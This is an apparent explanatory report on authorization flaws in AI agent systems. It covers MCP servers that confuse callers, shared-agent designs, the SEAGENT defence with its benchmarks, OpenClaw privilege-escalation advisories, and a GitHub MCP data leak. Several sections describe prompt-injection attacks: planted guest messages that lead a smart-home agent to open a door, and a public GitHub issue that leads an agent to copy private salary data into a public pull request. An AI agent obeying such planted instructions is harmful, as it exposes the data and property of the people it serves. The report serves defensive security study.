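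This measurement covers only the first of the three patterns. A server that requires a login may still mix up its callers afterwards, and Zhou and colleagues did not test for that directly. They examined 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. Those 119 are a selected group, since the tests required servers that let new client programs register themselves. Of these, 81 also logged in to another service on the user's behalf. Such a server has to keep the user's login matched to the login it uses at the other service for that same person.

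### What the MCP rules require

The protocol's history partly explains caller identity confusion, although Huang and colleagues attribute it to server developers rather than to the protocol. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first version, from November 2024, had no mandatory authentication for remote servers. The protocol added OAuth in March 2025, so developers who published servers before then had no authorization rules to follow. The requirement that servers check whether a token was meant for them followed in June.

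Model Context Protocol's authorization rules are optional for web servers. If a server adopts them, clients must send a token with every request, even if they have just made another request. A user therefore needs their own token and cannot call the server merely because someone else has logged in.

The rules are less complete for the next step, from the MCP server to Slack. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass on the token it received from the client. The server must use a separate token from Slack's authorization server, but the rule doesn't require that token to belong to the caller. A server could check Ben's token correctly and then fetch the messages with the Slack token it stored for Ana.

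The guidance on stored data suggests a remedy. Since the current protocol has no sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the client an identifier to send back. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server must not accept possession of this identifier as proof of identity. It should store the data under the user's ID, taken from the verified token, and refuse the identifier if someone else presents it. The server can store Slack tokens in the same way. Each call may then use only the Slack token that its caller obtained, and if the caller has none, the server asks them to log in.

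A related rule covers applications instead of people. Some MCP servers send requests to an outside service under one fixed identity, whichever client program the user has chosen. Once the user has approved that identity, the outside service may skip its consent page, even if a later request comes from a different, malicious client. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires these servers to get the user's consent separately for each client that has registered itself.

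Huang and colleagues propose creating a session when a client first connects and tying the token, the client's identity and the connection to it. This fix needs some revision because the July 2026 protocol release removed both the opening handshake and the session identifier, as the news site Forkast reported. Servers that follow the new version have to identify the caller from the token on each request. Another weakness is that the paper's sample code compares a name supplied by the caller with a name stored beside the token. Unless something else proves the supplied name, this check resembles ServiceNow's matching of email addresses.

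### One token for a whole organization

A server can tell callers apart only if they use different credentials. Some organizations give every employee the same token or key. The server would then treat Ana and Ben as one principal, and a caller-bound check would pass them both.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes the problems that arise when a whole organization shares one token. The logs show every action under the same identity, so investigators cannot tell who did what. A break-in on any employee's computer exposes the token, and replacing it means updating everyone's settings. If a finance team needs revenue forecasts and an engineering team needs server logs, a token that works for both gives each team access to both the forecasts and the logs. The three writers work for companies in the security and MCP business, and they do not measure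 how common shared tokens are. The share of live servers that use a fixed token or key, 29%, is only a loose guide because, as Zhou and colleagues note, such tokens often serve a single user.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a large company where each team had set up authentication for its own MCP servers, some with one key for all callers. When an employee left, somebody had to contact every team to remove that person's access. With a shared key, removing one person's access also means changing the key for everyone else.

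Errico and colleagues recommend that each user log in to each service separately through OAuth. This solves the identity problem but can require many logins. An official extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the MCP project now describes as stable, reduces the effort by letting an organization grant access to MCP servers through its central identity service. Employees get access to their servers the first time they log in.

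Some older systems accept only a single key, so employees cannot log in to them individually. Kumar and colleagues handle these systems with a gateway. The employee logs in to the gateway, which checks whether this person may use the system's service account. If so, the gateway attaches the account's credential and forwards the call. The employee's computer never receives the credential, and the log records both the person and the account. The company in the earlier example could have used such a check for its overnight jobs if each job had carried the name of the contractor who queued it.

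The check decides only whether someone may use the account. Once a call passes, the system behind the gateway grants it the account's full rights, so an analyst with access to the data warehouse's service account could still read the engineering logs unless the gateway also limits individual tools or queries. Kumar and colleagues run their gateway in production in front of dozens of servers, but they give no figures on how much misuse it has prevented. An organization that adopts this design also has to revoke the old shared keys, since an employee who kept a copy could otherwise call the system directly.

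## Shared agents: one assistant acting for people with different rights

An MCP server that caches a login doesn't distinguish between its callers when it contacts the outside system. A shared agent can also confuse the people it acts for, even when every login is sound, because its model reads text from several people together and chooses the next tool call from all of it. Ji and colleagues simulated a smart home where owners may open the front door and guests may only leave messages. A guest who wants the door open has to get the shared agent to open it in an owner's name.

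### How a shared context loses the requester

A language model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each marked with a role, usually system (the operator's instructions), user or assistant. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this format has a single user role however many people take part. Developers who connect several people to one agent therefore put everyone's messages into that role and write the speakers' names into the text. Training also typically scores each response with one number and gives the model no separate representation of who holds which rights.

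When an owner's request and a guest's message are in the same context, the model can tell them apart only by other text in that context. If the guest's message leads the model to call the door tool during the owner's session, the call carries the owner's credential. The engine would have denied D(guest, open, door, c), but it receives D(owner, open, door, c′) and allows it. Unlike the ServiceNow case, where the name on the request was false, the session here does belong to the owner, even though the guest's message prompted the call.

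*Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same weakness among apps that share a ChatGPT conversation, where nothing in the design attributes content to the app that wrote it. The apps share context because the model can plan a trip with a flight app and a calendar app only if it sees the output of both. A household agent has a similar reason to share context between users, since it can't tell an owner what the guests wrote without reading it.

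Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 models enforce users' different access rights when the model itself does the checking. In one scenario, an engineer and a human resources (HR) director question an agent that guards a salary database, and only the director may see the contents. Some of the simulated users claimed an authorization they didn't have. The researchers marked the speakers in three ways, including explicit tags. The models could enforce the access rules to some extent, but privacy violations increased as the conversations went on. Relying on the model for this check would therefore be riskiest in long conversations.

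Attacks can also succeed when parts of the agent are separated, as Ji and colleagues found when they tested two defences in the smart home. IsolateGPT runs each tool in its own compartment, under a central model that plans the task. Text planted in a document store reached the planner and led it to open the door. CaMeL has one model plan the tool calls from the user's request alone, while a second model handles untrusted text. An owner asked CaMeL to give her daughter access to the door, using the ID in a recent message. Text added to the message changed the ID without changing the plan, so the wrong person got access.

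### Two definitions of escalation

Ji and colleagues define escalation as any action outside T_q, the minimal set of actions that the user's query requires. They count a call's arguments as part of the action, so granting door access to the wrong ID is escalation even though the owner asked the agent to grant access.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack by access rights instead. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a requester and a resource. The attack occurs when an agent uses its own access to a target for a user, and

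(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

The paper's example is an employee who asks to see everybody's salary. The employee may not open the HR database, but the agent may, and it answers. The two definitions disagree about this case and about both ways in which a guest might get the door open:

| Case | Outside the minimal set? | Beyond the requester's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for all salaries, and the agent reads the HR database | No | Yes |
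| A guest asks the agent to open the door, and it does | No | Yes |
| An owner asks for messages, and a guest's text leads the agent to open the door | Yes | No, because the system counts the owner as the requester |

A shared agent needs protection in all three cases, so an operator who adopts only one of the definitions will miss at least one case. The access-rights definition is easier to enforce if the system knows who the requester is. Ji and colleagues call T_q "oracle-defined", meaning that only an imagined observer who knew exactly what the user meant could list its members. Their defence, SEAGENT, replaces T_q with a condition that a program can check, which is whether text from a doubtful source could have influenced a dangerous call.

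### How SEAGENT follows information

SEAGENT is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules binds every program, whatever it tries to do. An operator first gives each tool five labels. Three describe the operation: what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), and how much harm it could cause (low, moderate or high sensitivity). The other two describe the result: whether it contains personal data, and whether it is trusted or "unfiltered", meaning it could include hostile text. Document databases get the two result labels, and agents get only the trust label.

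When a user sends a query, SEAGENT starts a graph with an arrow from the user to the agent. It adds an arrow from the agent to a tool for each call, and one back when the tool returns a result. It also adds an arrow between two agents when one sends the other a message. A path through the graph shows which sources could have influenced a call, though not whether they did.

Each rule consists of a path pattern, a condition on the labels along the path, and an outcome (allow the call, deny it or ask the user). Before a tool runs, the engine checks the rules from most to least specific and applies the first match. If no rule matches, it allows the call, whereas Cedar would deny it. When SEAGENT asks a user, the user can also choose to always allow the pattern, and the engine then stores a permanent exception. SEAGENT keeps separate contexts, graphs and memories for each user, but the paper does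 not list the rules among the separate components. One resident's exception might therefore apply to the whole household, and anyone who installs the system for several people should check this.

Tracing across agents matters when a household installs a third-party agent. In another of the paper's cases, a web search agent with hidden hostile instructions and no access to the smart lock asks the trusted lock agent to unlock the door. SEAGENT traces the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock, and denies the call because the search agent is unfiltered and the lock is highly sensitive.

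The paper is not entirely clear about how far this tracing extends. Its pseudocode compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, so one wildcard stands for exactly one step between source and tool. On that reading, a request that passed through two trusted agents would not match the rule. The text describes broader coverage, including direct calls by an untrusted agent, so the program may treat wildcards more loosely than the pseudocode does.

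SEAGENT clears the graph and the agent's context after it finishes each query. Clearing only the graph would leave hostile text in the context with no record of its source. Keeping both would raise false alarms, because a web search in the morning would still be connected to an unrelated request in the afternoon. But people refer back to earlier queries, so SEAGENT stores past queries and results with their origin. A separate model selects the entries that a new query needs, and SEAGENT restores their text and their arrows in the graph, so an unfiltered message still counts as unfiltered when it returns a week later.

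### One rule in the smart home

The main rule against hostile text in tool results denies a call to tool B if the graph contains a path

tool A → any node → tool B

where A is external and unfiltered, and B writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity.

Suppose that an owner asks the agent to read the guests' messages, and one of them contains an instruction to open the door. The graph then runs from the owner to the agent, from the agent to the message tool, and back. The agent next tries to call the door tool, which would complete the path

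message tool → agent → door tool

If the operator has labelled the message tool as external and unfiltered, and the door tool as a high-sensitivity execution tool, the rule matches and the door stays shut. This works even if SEAGENT doesn't detect that the guest's text is an attack.

The result depends heavily on the label given to the tool that reads messages. An operator could reasonably label it local if the messages are stored on a computer in the house. The rule would then not match, and the engine would allow the call because no other rule blocks it. Labels are also fixed for each tool, so a message from the owner's daughter is trusted no more than one from a stranger. If the owner asks the agent to read her daughter's ID from a message and give the daughter access, the path is the same as in the attack, so SEAGENT refuses this legitimate request. Changing the rule's outcome from deny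 to ask would let the owner decide.

The paper's rules don't stop a guest who, in his own session, asks the agent to open the door. The path runs from the guest to the agent to the door and includes no doubtful tool, database or agent, so no rule matches and the system allows the request by default. An operator can't simply add a rule against guests, because the published rule language has labels for tools, agents and databases but not for users. An ordinary permission check on the guest is still needed to refuse the request.

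Per-user isolation should prevent the simplest attack in the smart home, in which the researchers joined a guest's text directly to an owner's request. It can't fully separate guests from owners, because the message tool is meant to carry text between them. That text enters the owner's session as a tool result, and the flow rule has to catch it there.

### What the tests measured

Ji and colleagues compared SEAGENT with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT on two collections of attacks. InjecAgent has 80 tools and plants hostile text in tool results; the researchers added a version that plants it in retrieved documents. AgentDojo has 74 tools and simulates office work, banking, Slack and travel. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

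| Attack | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful actions | 7.19% to 21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.32% to 46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted documents, read by the planner | 49.67% to 80.00% | 42.98% to 54.55% | 0% |
| Planted documents, read in a tool's compartment | Same test as above | 3.27% to 5.88% | 0% |

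SEAGENT's clearest advantage over IsolateGPT in protection is against planted documents. The zeros are not very surprising, because the rules deny attacks that run from an unfiltered source to a sensitive tool. If the labels are correct, the engine blocks such an attack however persuasive the text is. The experiments therefore show that a few general rules cover these two collections, but they provide little evidence about attacks that follow a different path.

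The researchers did not test a direct attack by one user on another, relying instead on their argument for isolation. For untrusted agents, they worked through a case because no large benchmark existed. Their threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the system, and they cite studies in which attackers adapted to a defence and broke it, but they report no attack designed specifically against SEAGENT. An attacker designing one would probably look for a tool that carries other people's text under a trusted label.

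The threat model assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier, and the reported protection depends on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. On InjecAgent's tools, the language model and the human annotators agreed closely overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on sensitivity (0.77). For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages low in sensitivity while the annotators rated it moderate, and only moderate and high ratings trigger the main rule.

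To measure how much the defence disrupts ordinary work, Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a collection of 214 tasks with 52 tools, and rewrote its conversations as single requests. Correctness is the share of tool calls and arguments that match the right answer. A false alarm is a harmless task that the defence treats as an attack.

| Tools in the task | Correctness, unprotected | Correctness, IsolateGPT | Correctness, SEAGENT | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAGENT |
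|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

SEAGENT raised only two false alarms. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The SEAGENT paper suggests preventing these false alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would work, but anybody can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let text planted there reach the patient's records.

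The memory component was off in those runs. With it on, and with the original conversations, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the difference modest, but on tasks with two tools correctness fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. One-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83. Ji and colleagues attribute the extra time to the memory model's fixed overhead, which is a larger share of the total time in short conversations.

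Longer tasks with several agents gave better results. On a benchmark from AWS, agents met 74.24% of the goals in travel planning with SEAGENT and 71.97% without it. In mortgage applications, they met 63.11% with it and 52.46% without it. SEAGENT also reduced the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by about a third in travel planning and 39% in mortgage applications. However, the benchmark's tools were simulations without enough detail to label, so SEAGENT ran with no labels or security rules. The token savings come from its memory component, and the benchmark doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt such work.

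### Whose rights should count

SEAGENT tracks what influenced a call. A company also has to decide whose permissions the engine should check, and there are three common answers.

One approach is to check the user's rights. The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026) describes personal assistants that work this way, in which the agent inherits its owner's access and loses it when the owner does. This is simple and stops an employee from using the agent to exceed their own access. But an agent might use every permission its user holds, including ones the user has forgotten. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott, head of security at the data security company Immuta, argues that an agent deserves less trust than the person it works for, because it finishes tasks in ways that nobody anticipated when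 granting the permissions. He offers no measurements, but the smart home example supports his point, since the guest's message exploits the owner's full rights.

Another answer is to check the agent's own rights, usually those of a service account that many people share. *AI Agents Are Becoming Privilege Escalation Paths* (The Hacker News, 2026), contributed by the security vendor Wing Security, gives the example of a marketing agent with broad access to customer data. A new hire with few permissions asks it why customers are leaving, and its reply includes details about specific customers that he could not have looked up himself. Only the agent appears in the log. Of the three answers, this one is the most likely to create a context gap.

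The third answer is to allow only what both hold. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a policy engine that computes

effective permissions = user's departments ∩ agent's capabilities

If the system must authorize both the user and the agent, the agent can narrow the user's access but never widen it. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* recommends linking the two identities in each request so the system can authorize and log both. This is the most cautious of the three approaches and seems the best default for a shared agent. However, conditions such as time can make it refuse more requests than the owner intends.

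The contractor who queued an overnight export shows how. Written as pairs of folder and time, the two sets of rights are

contractor = {(public, office hours)}

service account = {(public, night), (restricted, night)}

The sets have no pair in common, so if each job carries the name of whoever queued it, the service account can't export anything for the contractor at any hour. The engine blocks the contractor's export of the restricted folder, which closes the gap, but it also blocks a night export of the public folder, even though the contractor could export the same files by hand the next morning.

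The company could intersect only the folders and ignore the time conditions, much as Red Hat's formula compares departments without considering the time. The contractor and the account both have access to the public folder, so the harmless job would run. Ignoring the contractor's office-hours condition is safe only if it protects nothing at night. It would be unsafe if the company imposed the condition so that a supervisor could watch exports. Alternatively, the engine could check the contractor's rights at 3 p.m., when the contractor queues the job, and the account's rights at 2 a.m., when it runs. That satisfies both conditions but misses any change to the contractor's rights in between. Under either scheme, the nightly backup has to be handled separately because no person requested it. The company has to mark it as the account's own job and prevent contractors from using the mark.

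In the smart home, requiring both the user and the agent to have permission stops a guest who directly asks the agent to open the door. It doesn't stop an attack through a guest's message that the agent reads in the owner's session, because the owner and the agent are both allowed to open the door. A stricter rule would allow only actions permitted to everyone whose text the agent has read. This would block the call because the guest lacks permission, but it would also block the call when the owner wants to let in a guest who has sent a message from outside. SEAGENT's flow rule works similarly, but uses a label on the message tool instead of the guest's rights.

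### Answers that other people can read

These rules compare the agent with the person who asks, but in a shared channel other people also see the answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) takes an example from *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. A chief financial officer (CFO) adds an agent to a Slack channel under her own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the agent retrieves files that the CFO is allowed to read, and everyone in the channel learns what the chief executive earns.

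Checking the analyst's rights as well as the agent's would stop this particular answer. If the CFO asked the question herself in the same channel, both checks would pass and the analyst would still see the salaries. Kolhe therefore proposes to intersect the permissions of everyone who will see the output:

readable data = R(v₁) ∩ R(v₂) ∩ … ∩ R(vₙ)

where v₁ to vₙ are the members of the channel and R(v) is the data that member v may read. The system computes this before the agent retrieves anything, so the salary file never enters the model's context.

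Kolhe, who works at the identity software company Okta, stretches the idea when he presents ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw as another case of it. The outsider in that case had taken an administrator's identity, and a check on the audience would have approved the administrator. In real shared channels, though, the proposal addresses a gap that checks on the requester leave open. It also limits what the agent can tell the CFO in a channel to what the channel's least privileged member may read, so she would have to ask about salaries in a private conversation. Checking the membership when the agent answers may not be enough either, because in many channels a person who joins next month can read earlier messages.

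## OpenClaw: the same approval rule enforced on some paths and not others

Once an owner has decided whose permissions count, every part of the system has to apply that decision. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that people run on their own machines, has a rule that whoever approves a new device can't give it more access than they have themselves. But the program can give a device access through several routes, and in 2026 researchers repeatedly found routes that didn't check this. Some of them let a person with a minor permission become an administrator.

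### Scopes and device pairing

OpenClaw connects a language model to a computer's files, browser and command line, and to messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. It was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot and took its present name in January 2026. A central program called the Gateway authenticates connections and enforces access rules. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 security advisories for the platform between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The largest group, 121 advisories, concerned the interface programs use to connect to the Gateway. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts reported OpenClaw failures by type of weakness. Failures of authentication, authorization and privilege management are the largest type, at 35.3% of the total.

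A program connects to the Gateway either as an operator, such as a control panel or a script, or as a node, a machine that offers commands for the agent to use. An operator's scopes determine what it may do. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists ten, and five of them matter here:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| operator.read | Viewing status, logs and sessions |
| operator.write | Sending messages and invoking tools; includes operator.read |
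| operator.pairing | Approving, rejecting and removing devices |
| operator.approvals | Approving commands and plugin actions |
| operator.admin | Changing the configuration; includes every other operator scope |

A new device gets its scopes through pairing. It connects and requests a role and a set of scopes, and the Gateway stores the request as pending. An operator with the pairing scope then approves or rejects it. On approval, the Gateway gives the device a token that carries the scopes. If a paired device later requests more access, it keeps its existing access while the new request is pending. According to the guide to OpenClaw's device commands, operators should compare the requested access with the existing access before approving.

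The pairing scope alone should not be enough to approve every request. According to the documentation, an approver "can only mint or preserve scopes the caller already holds". Let H be the set of scopes that the approver holds, H⁺ the same set with every scope that its members include, and R the set that the device requests. The Gateway should approve only if

operator.pairing ∈ H⁺ and R ⊆ H⁺

Suppose Mia works on a help desk and holds only operator.pairing, which lets her connect her colleagues' phones. Her H⁺ is {operator.pairing}. A new laptop under her control requests operator.admin. The first condition holds, but the second fails because operator.admin is not in her H⁺, so the Gateway should refuse. If the program tests only the first condition, approving the laptop opens a context gap. The laptop receives an administrator's token, which Mia can use to change a configuration that she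 isn't allowed to change under her own login.

### The flaws in the order of their fixes

The first flaw let a device skip approval. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how a client that knew the Gateway's shared password or token could present an unapproved device and choose its own scopes, including operator.admin. The maintainers fixed this by requiring pairing for such sessions, apart from some existing exceptions for the control panel. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) reports another flaw, fixed in the same release, that relied partly on the Gateway automatically approving devices that connected from its own machine.

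OpenClaw also uses pairing to approve people who send the agent direct messages. GitLab's *GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9* (2026) describes a flaw in installations with several messaging accounts. Approving a sender on one account could also authorize that sender on another, because the lookup of stored approvals did not properly separate the accounts. The next release fixed the lookup.

In March the maintainers fixed a flaw in token rotation, which replaces a device's token with a new one. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27151 · Npm · Openclaw* explains that the Gateway compared the new token's scopes with those approved for the device, but not with the caller's own. Mia could have issued an administrator's token for any device that already had administrator approval. After the fix, the Gateway also compares the new token's scopes with the caller's.

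The main approval method had the same omission, so it let Mia approve scopes she did not hold, as in the laptop example above. The fix, described in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30535 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), changed two files. One now passes the caller's scopes to the approval function, and the other rejects any request that exceeds those scopes.

A third March flaw, CVE-2026-35625, let the Gateway grant a device more scopes without human approval. According to the security company Mondoo, when a paired device reconnected locally with the shared credential and requested more scopes, the Gateway could automatically raise its access from operator.read to operator.admin. Under OpenClaw's *Gateway-owned pairing*, the Gateway now does not automatically approve scope increases on reconnection.

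Operators can also approve a device by typing a pairing command. This command called the approval function without passing on the caller's scopes, according to the advisory for CVE-2026-33579, which GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026) reproduces. The omission "reopened" the escalation that the maintainers had closed in the main method six version numbers earlier. The new fix made the command pass the scopes.

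Separate code handled node approval, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) records that this code did not check the approver's scopes either. Under the current rules, the scopes an approver needs depend on the commands the node offers. A node with no commands requires only operator.pairing, one with ordinary commands also requires operator.write, and one that can run system commands requires operator.pairing and operator.admin.

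The next flaw was in the rule's first condition. OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026) describes a node approval method that accepted operator.write when it should have required operator.pairing. Someone who could send messages through the Gateway but had no authority over devices could therefore approve a node capable of running commands.

The pairing command was also available in ordinary chats. GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) describes how people allowed to give the agent commands in a chat, but not strangers, could issue setup codes for new devices without being the owner or holding the pairing or admin scope. The codes led to credentials that worked until somebody removed them by hand, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32905* (2026).

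The table gives the score from the public vulnerability (CVE) record where there is one, and the advisory's score for the other two. OpenClaw version numbers start with the year and month.

| Flaw | Path | First fixed version | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-553v-f69r-656j | Connecting with the shared credential | 2026.2.25 | 5.3, Medium |
| GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9 | Messaging on a second account | 2026.2.26 | 3.7, Low |
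| CVE-2026-32922 | Rotating a token | 2026.3.11 | 9.4, Critical |
| CVE-2026-35639 | Approving a device (main method) | 2026.3.22 | 8.7, High |
| CVE-2026-35625 | Reconnecting locally | 2026.3.25 | 8.5, High |
| CVE-2026-33579 | Approving a device (typed command) | 2026.3.28 | 9.4, Critical |
| CVE-2026-33577 | Approving a node | 2026.3.28 | 8.6, High |
| CVE-2026-42426 | Approving a node | 2026.4.8 | 8.7, High |
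| CVE-2026-32905 (GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5) | Issuing a setup code in a chat | 2026.5.4 | 8.7, High |

The first flaw affected only versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. The records for the others give no starting version.

The severity scores differ between sources, so they are only approximate. CVE-2026-35639 is scored 8.7 in OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026) but 9.4 in Positive Technologies' copy of the advisory, because only the second score includes harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one. GitHub rates CVE-2026-42426 as moderate, according to OSV's *GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf* (2026), but the CVE record rates it high.

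### Later flaws and the trust model

More pairing flaws followed. The March fix had limited the scopes of a new token issued through rotation, but until version 2026.4.8 a caller could still use rotation to obtain a token for a role that nobody had approved for the device (OSV's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026)). A less serious flaw let a paired device act on requests that belonged to other devices (GitLab's *GHSA-xrq9-jm7v-g9h7* (2026)). Until version 2026.5.26, a device session could also regain a node's access after an operator had revoked it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53843* (2026) rates the severity of this flaw at 8.7.

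In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported on a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The reviewers confirmed 24 flaws, none critical, and the maintainers fixed them in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. One recurring problem was that permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of an agent's request to the next. A few days later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a missing authorization check in OpenClaw's Slack component as high severity.

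The severity of the pairing flaws depends on who shares a Gateway. On a laptop whose only user is already an administrator, there is no lower-privileged user to restrain. OpenClaw's documentation describes scopes as a guardrail among operators who trust one another and recommends separate Gateways for people who don't. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the founder of OpenClaw writes that the platform is built for "one trusted person per agent" and that the maintainers had closed 746 of 1,309 reported vulnerabilities as invalid by the end of April.

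That defence covers only part of the problem. The same post lists wider scopes after reconnection and mistakes in approval paths as real bugs, and notes that companies now run OpenClaw in production. The current documentation includes a sample configuration with a restricted role for guests. Even on a personal machine, a stolen token with only the pairing scope should give a thief little access, but several of these flaws would have let the thief turn it into an administrator's token.

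### Why fixing one path at a time failed

Three releases in March added the same comparison in three places: token rotation, the main approval method and the typed command. The fixes did what they were meant to do, but the rule protects the platform only if

G(k) ⊆ H⁺(k) for every path k

where G(k) is the set of scopes that a device gains through path k, and H⁺(k) is the set available to whoever used that path. An attacker needs only one path on which this fails, just as one weak channel was enough at ServiceNow. A patch to one path leaves the others as they were, and developers can add a new path without the check the following week.

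The fix in version 2026.3.22 gave the approval function a new input, the caller's scopes, but apparently didn't make the function refuse when that input was missing, because the typed command, which never supplied the scopes, still approved requests in that version without the comparison.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of OpenClaw's flaws to the way each part of the program makes its own decisions about trust. They found 13 advisories in which the code for a messaging service identified approved senders by something users can change, such as a display name, instead of a permanent ID. Developers had made this mistake separately for multiple services. The researchers argue that a single shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13. The pairing flaws suggest that sharing a function is not always enough, because the typed command did call a shared function, and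 the escalation still worked because that function accepted an incomplete call.

The same inconsistency appeared outside pairing. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a chat command that let an operator with the write scope change the list of people allowed to message the agent, even though the direct method correctly required operator.admin. In another case, the maintainers used a hand-maintained list to protect sensitive settings from the agent. The list omitted some newer settings, so the agent could change them (GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026)). A hand-maintained list of the paths that need a scope check would go out of date in the same way.

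### What would have prevented the recurrence

A sturdier design would allow only one function to attach scopes to a device or session, and every path would have to use it. Checking at this point matters because token rotation and the first flaw in the table granted scopes without going through an approval. The function would work in three steps:

1. If the caller's scopes are missing, refuse.
2. Work out which scopes the device would hold afterwards.
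3. Refuse unless the caller holds, or holds a scope that includes, every one of them.

The first step makes a forgotten input cause a visible failure. The typed command would have rejected every request, so its developers would have noticed the first time they tried it. They might have noticed even sooner, because OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, whose compiler can reject a call that omits a required input.

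The first administrator, however, has no existing administrator to approve them. The current documentation describes one explicit exception for this case, which lets the owner use the Gateway's own machine to create a short-lived, single-use code tied to one browser's key. Connecting locally or knowing the shared password is not enough to qualify for the exception. An explicit exception like this is much easier to audit than a rule that lets a request through whenever information is missing.

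The second step addresses a flaw in repeated pairing. OSV's *CVE-2026-53852* describes how, before version 2026.4.25, a device that paired again and requested an empty set of scopes could skip the check and recover broader scopes than intended. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a comparison with the requested scopes would always succeed, and the function must instead compare the scopes that the device will end up with. The flaw's severity was low, at 2.3, but it shows that a device could still avoid the comparison after the March fixes.

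The caller's scopes also have to come from a source that the caller can't alter. Another OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-44118, arose because the program trusted a client-supplied label indicating whether the client was acting for the owner. According to The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026), the maintainers now issue different tokens to owners and non-owners and determine owner status from the token alone. *ASTELD* (2026) describes a more severe case, rated 9.9, in which the Gateway accepted administrative scopes that the client declared for itself.

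A shared function can't protect a path that bypasses it, so the maintainers also need a test that tries the rule on every path. With ten scopes, an approver can hold any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. For each set, the test can request each scope alone and the empty set, which makes 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 cases per path, few enough to run before every release. It should also try each request with the caller's scopes missing. After each attempt, the test should check which scopes the device holds, since a path can report a refusal and still leave a token behind. The program should supply the list of paths so that new commands are tested automatically.

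Such a test would have found the missing comparisons in March. It would also have found CVE-2026-42426, because an approver with only operator.write would have been able to admit a node. It would have missed the approval that was valid on a second messaging account unless the test installation had two accounts. To find the session that regained its access, the test would also have had to revoke a device and let it reconnect.

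A test's expected result must come from the access rule, not from the program's existing behaviour. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's code for Telegram had a test confirming that the agent accepted group messages from people whose usernames were on the approved list. The test passed, and the developers regarded the behaviour as a feature. When they later recognized it as a vulnerability, they kept the test, renamed it and reversed the expected result.

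## GitHub: one token for public and private repositories

OpenClaw's pairing flaws came from missing checks, but on GitHub an outsider could get private data out of an agent even though GitHub checked every request and answered each one correctly. GitHub keeps each project in a repository, and its access policy depends on whether the repository is public or private. Anyone with an account may post in a public repository, but only people the owner has admitted may read a private one. The owner's agent often has a single token that covers both kinds.

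### How private data reached a public page

Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025). Its researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to a demonstration account through GitHub's own MCP server. The account had a public repository with a Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal information.

They posted an issue (a bug report or request that any GitHub user can file) in the public repository and included instructions for an agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent followed the planted instructions, reading private data and copying it into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private repositories and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

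GitHub's rules give these decisions for the requests involved:

| Principal | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Read the private repository | Deny |
| Outsider | Post an issue in the public repository | Allow |
| Owner, through the agent | Read the issue | Allow |
| Owner, through the agent | Read the private repository | Allow |
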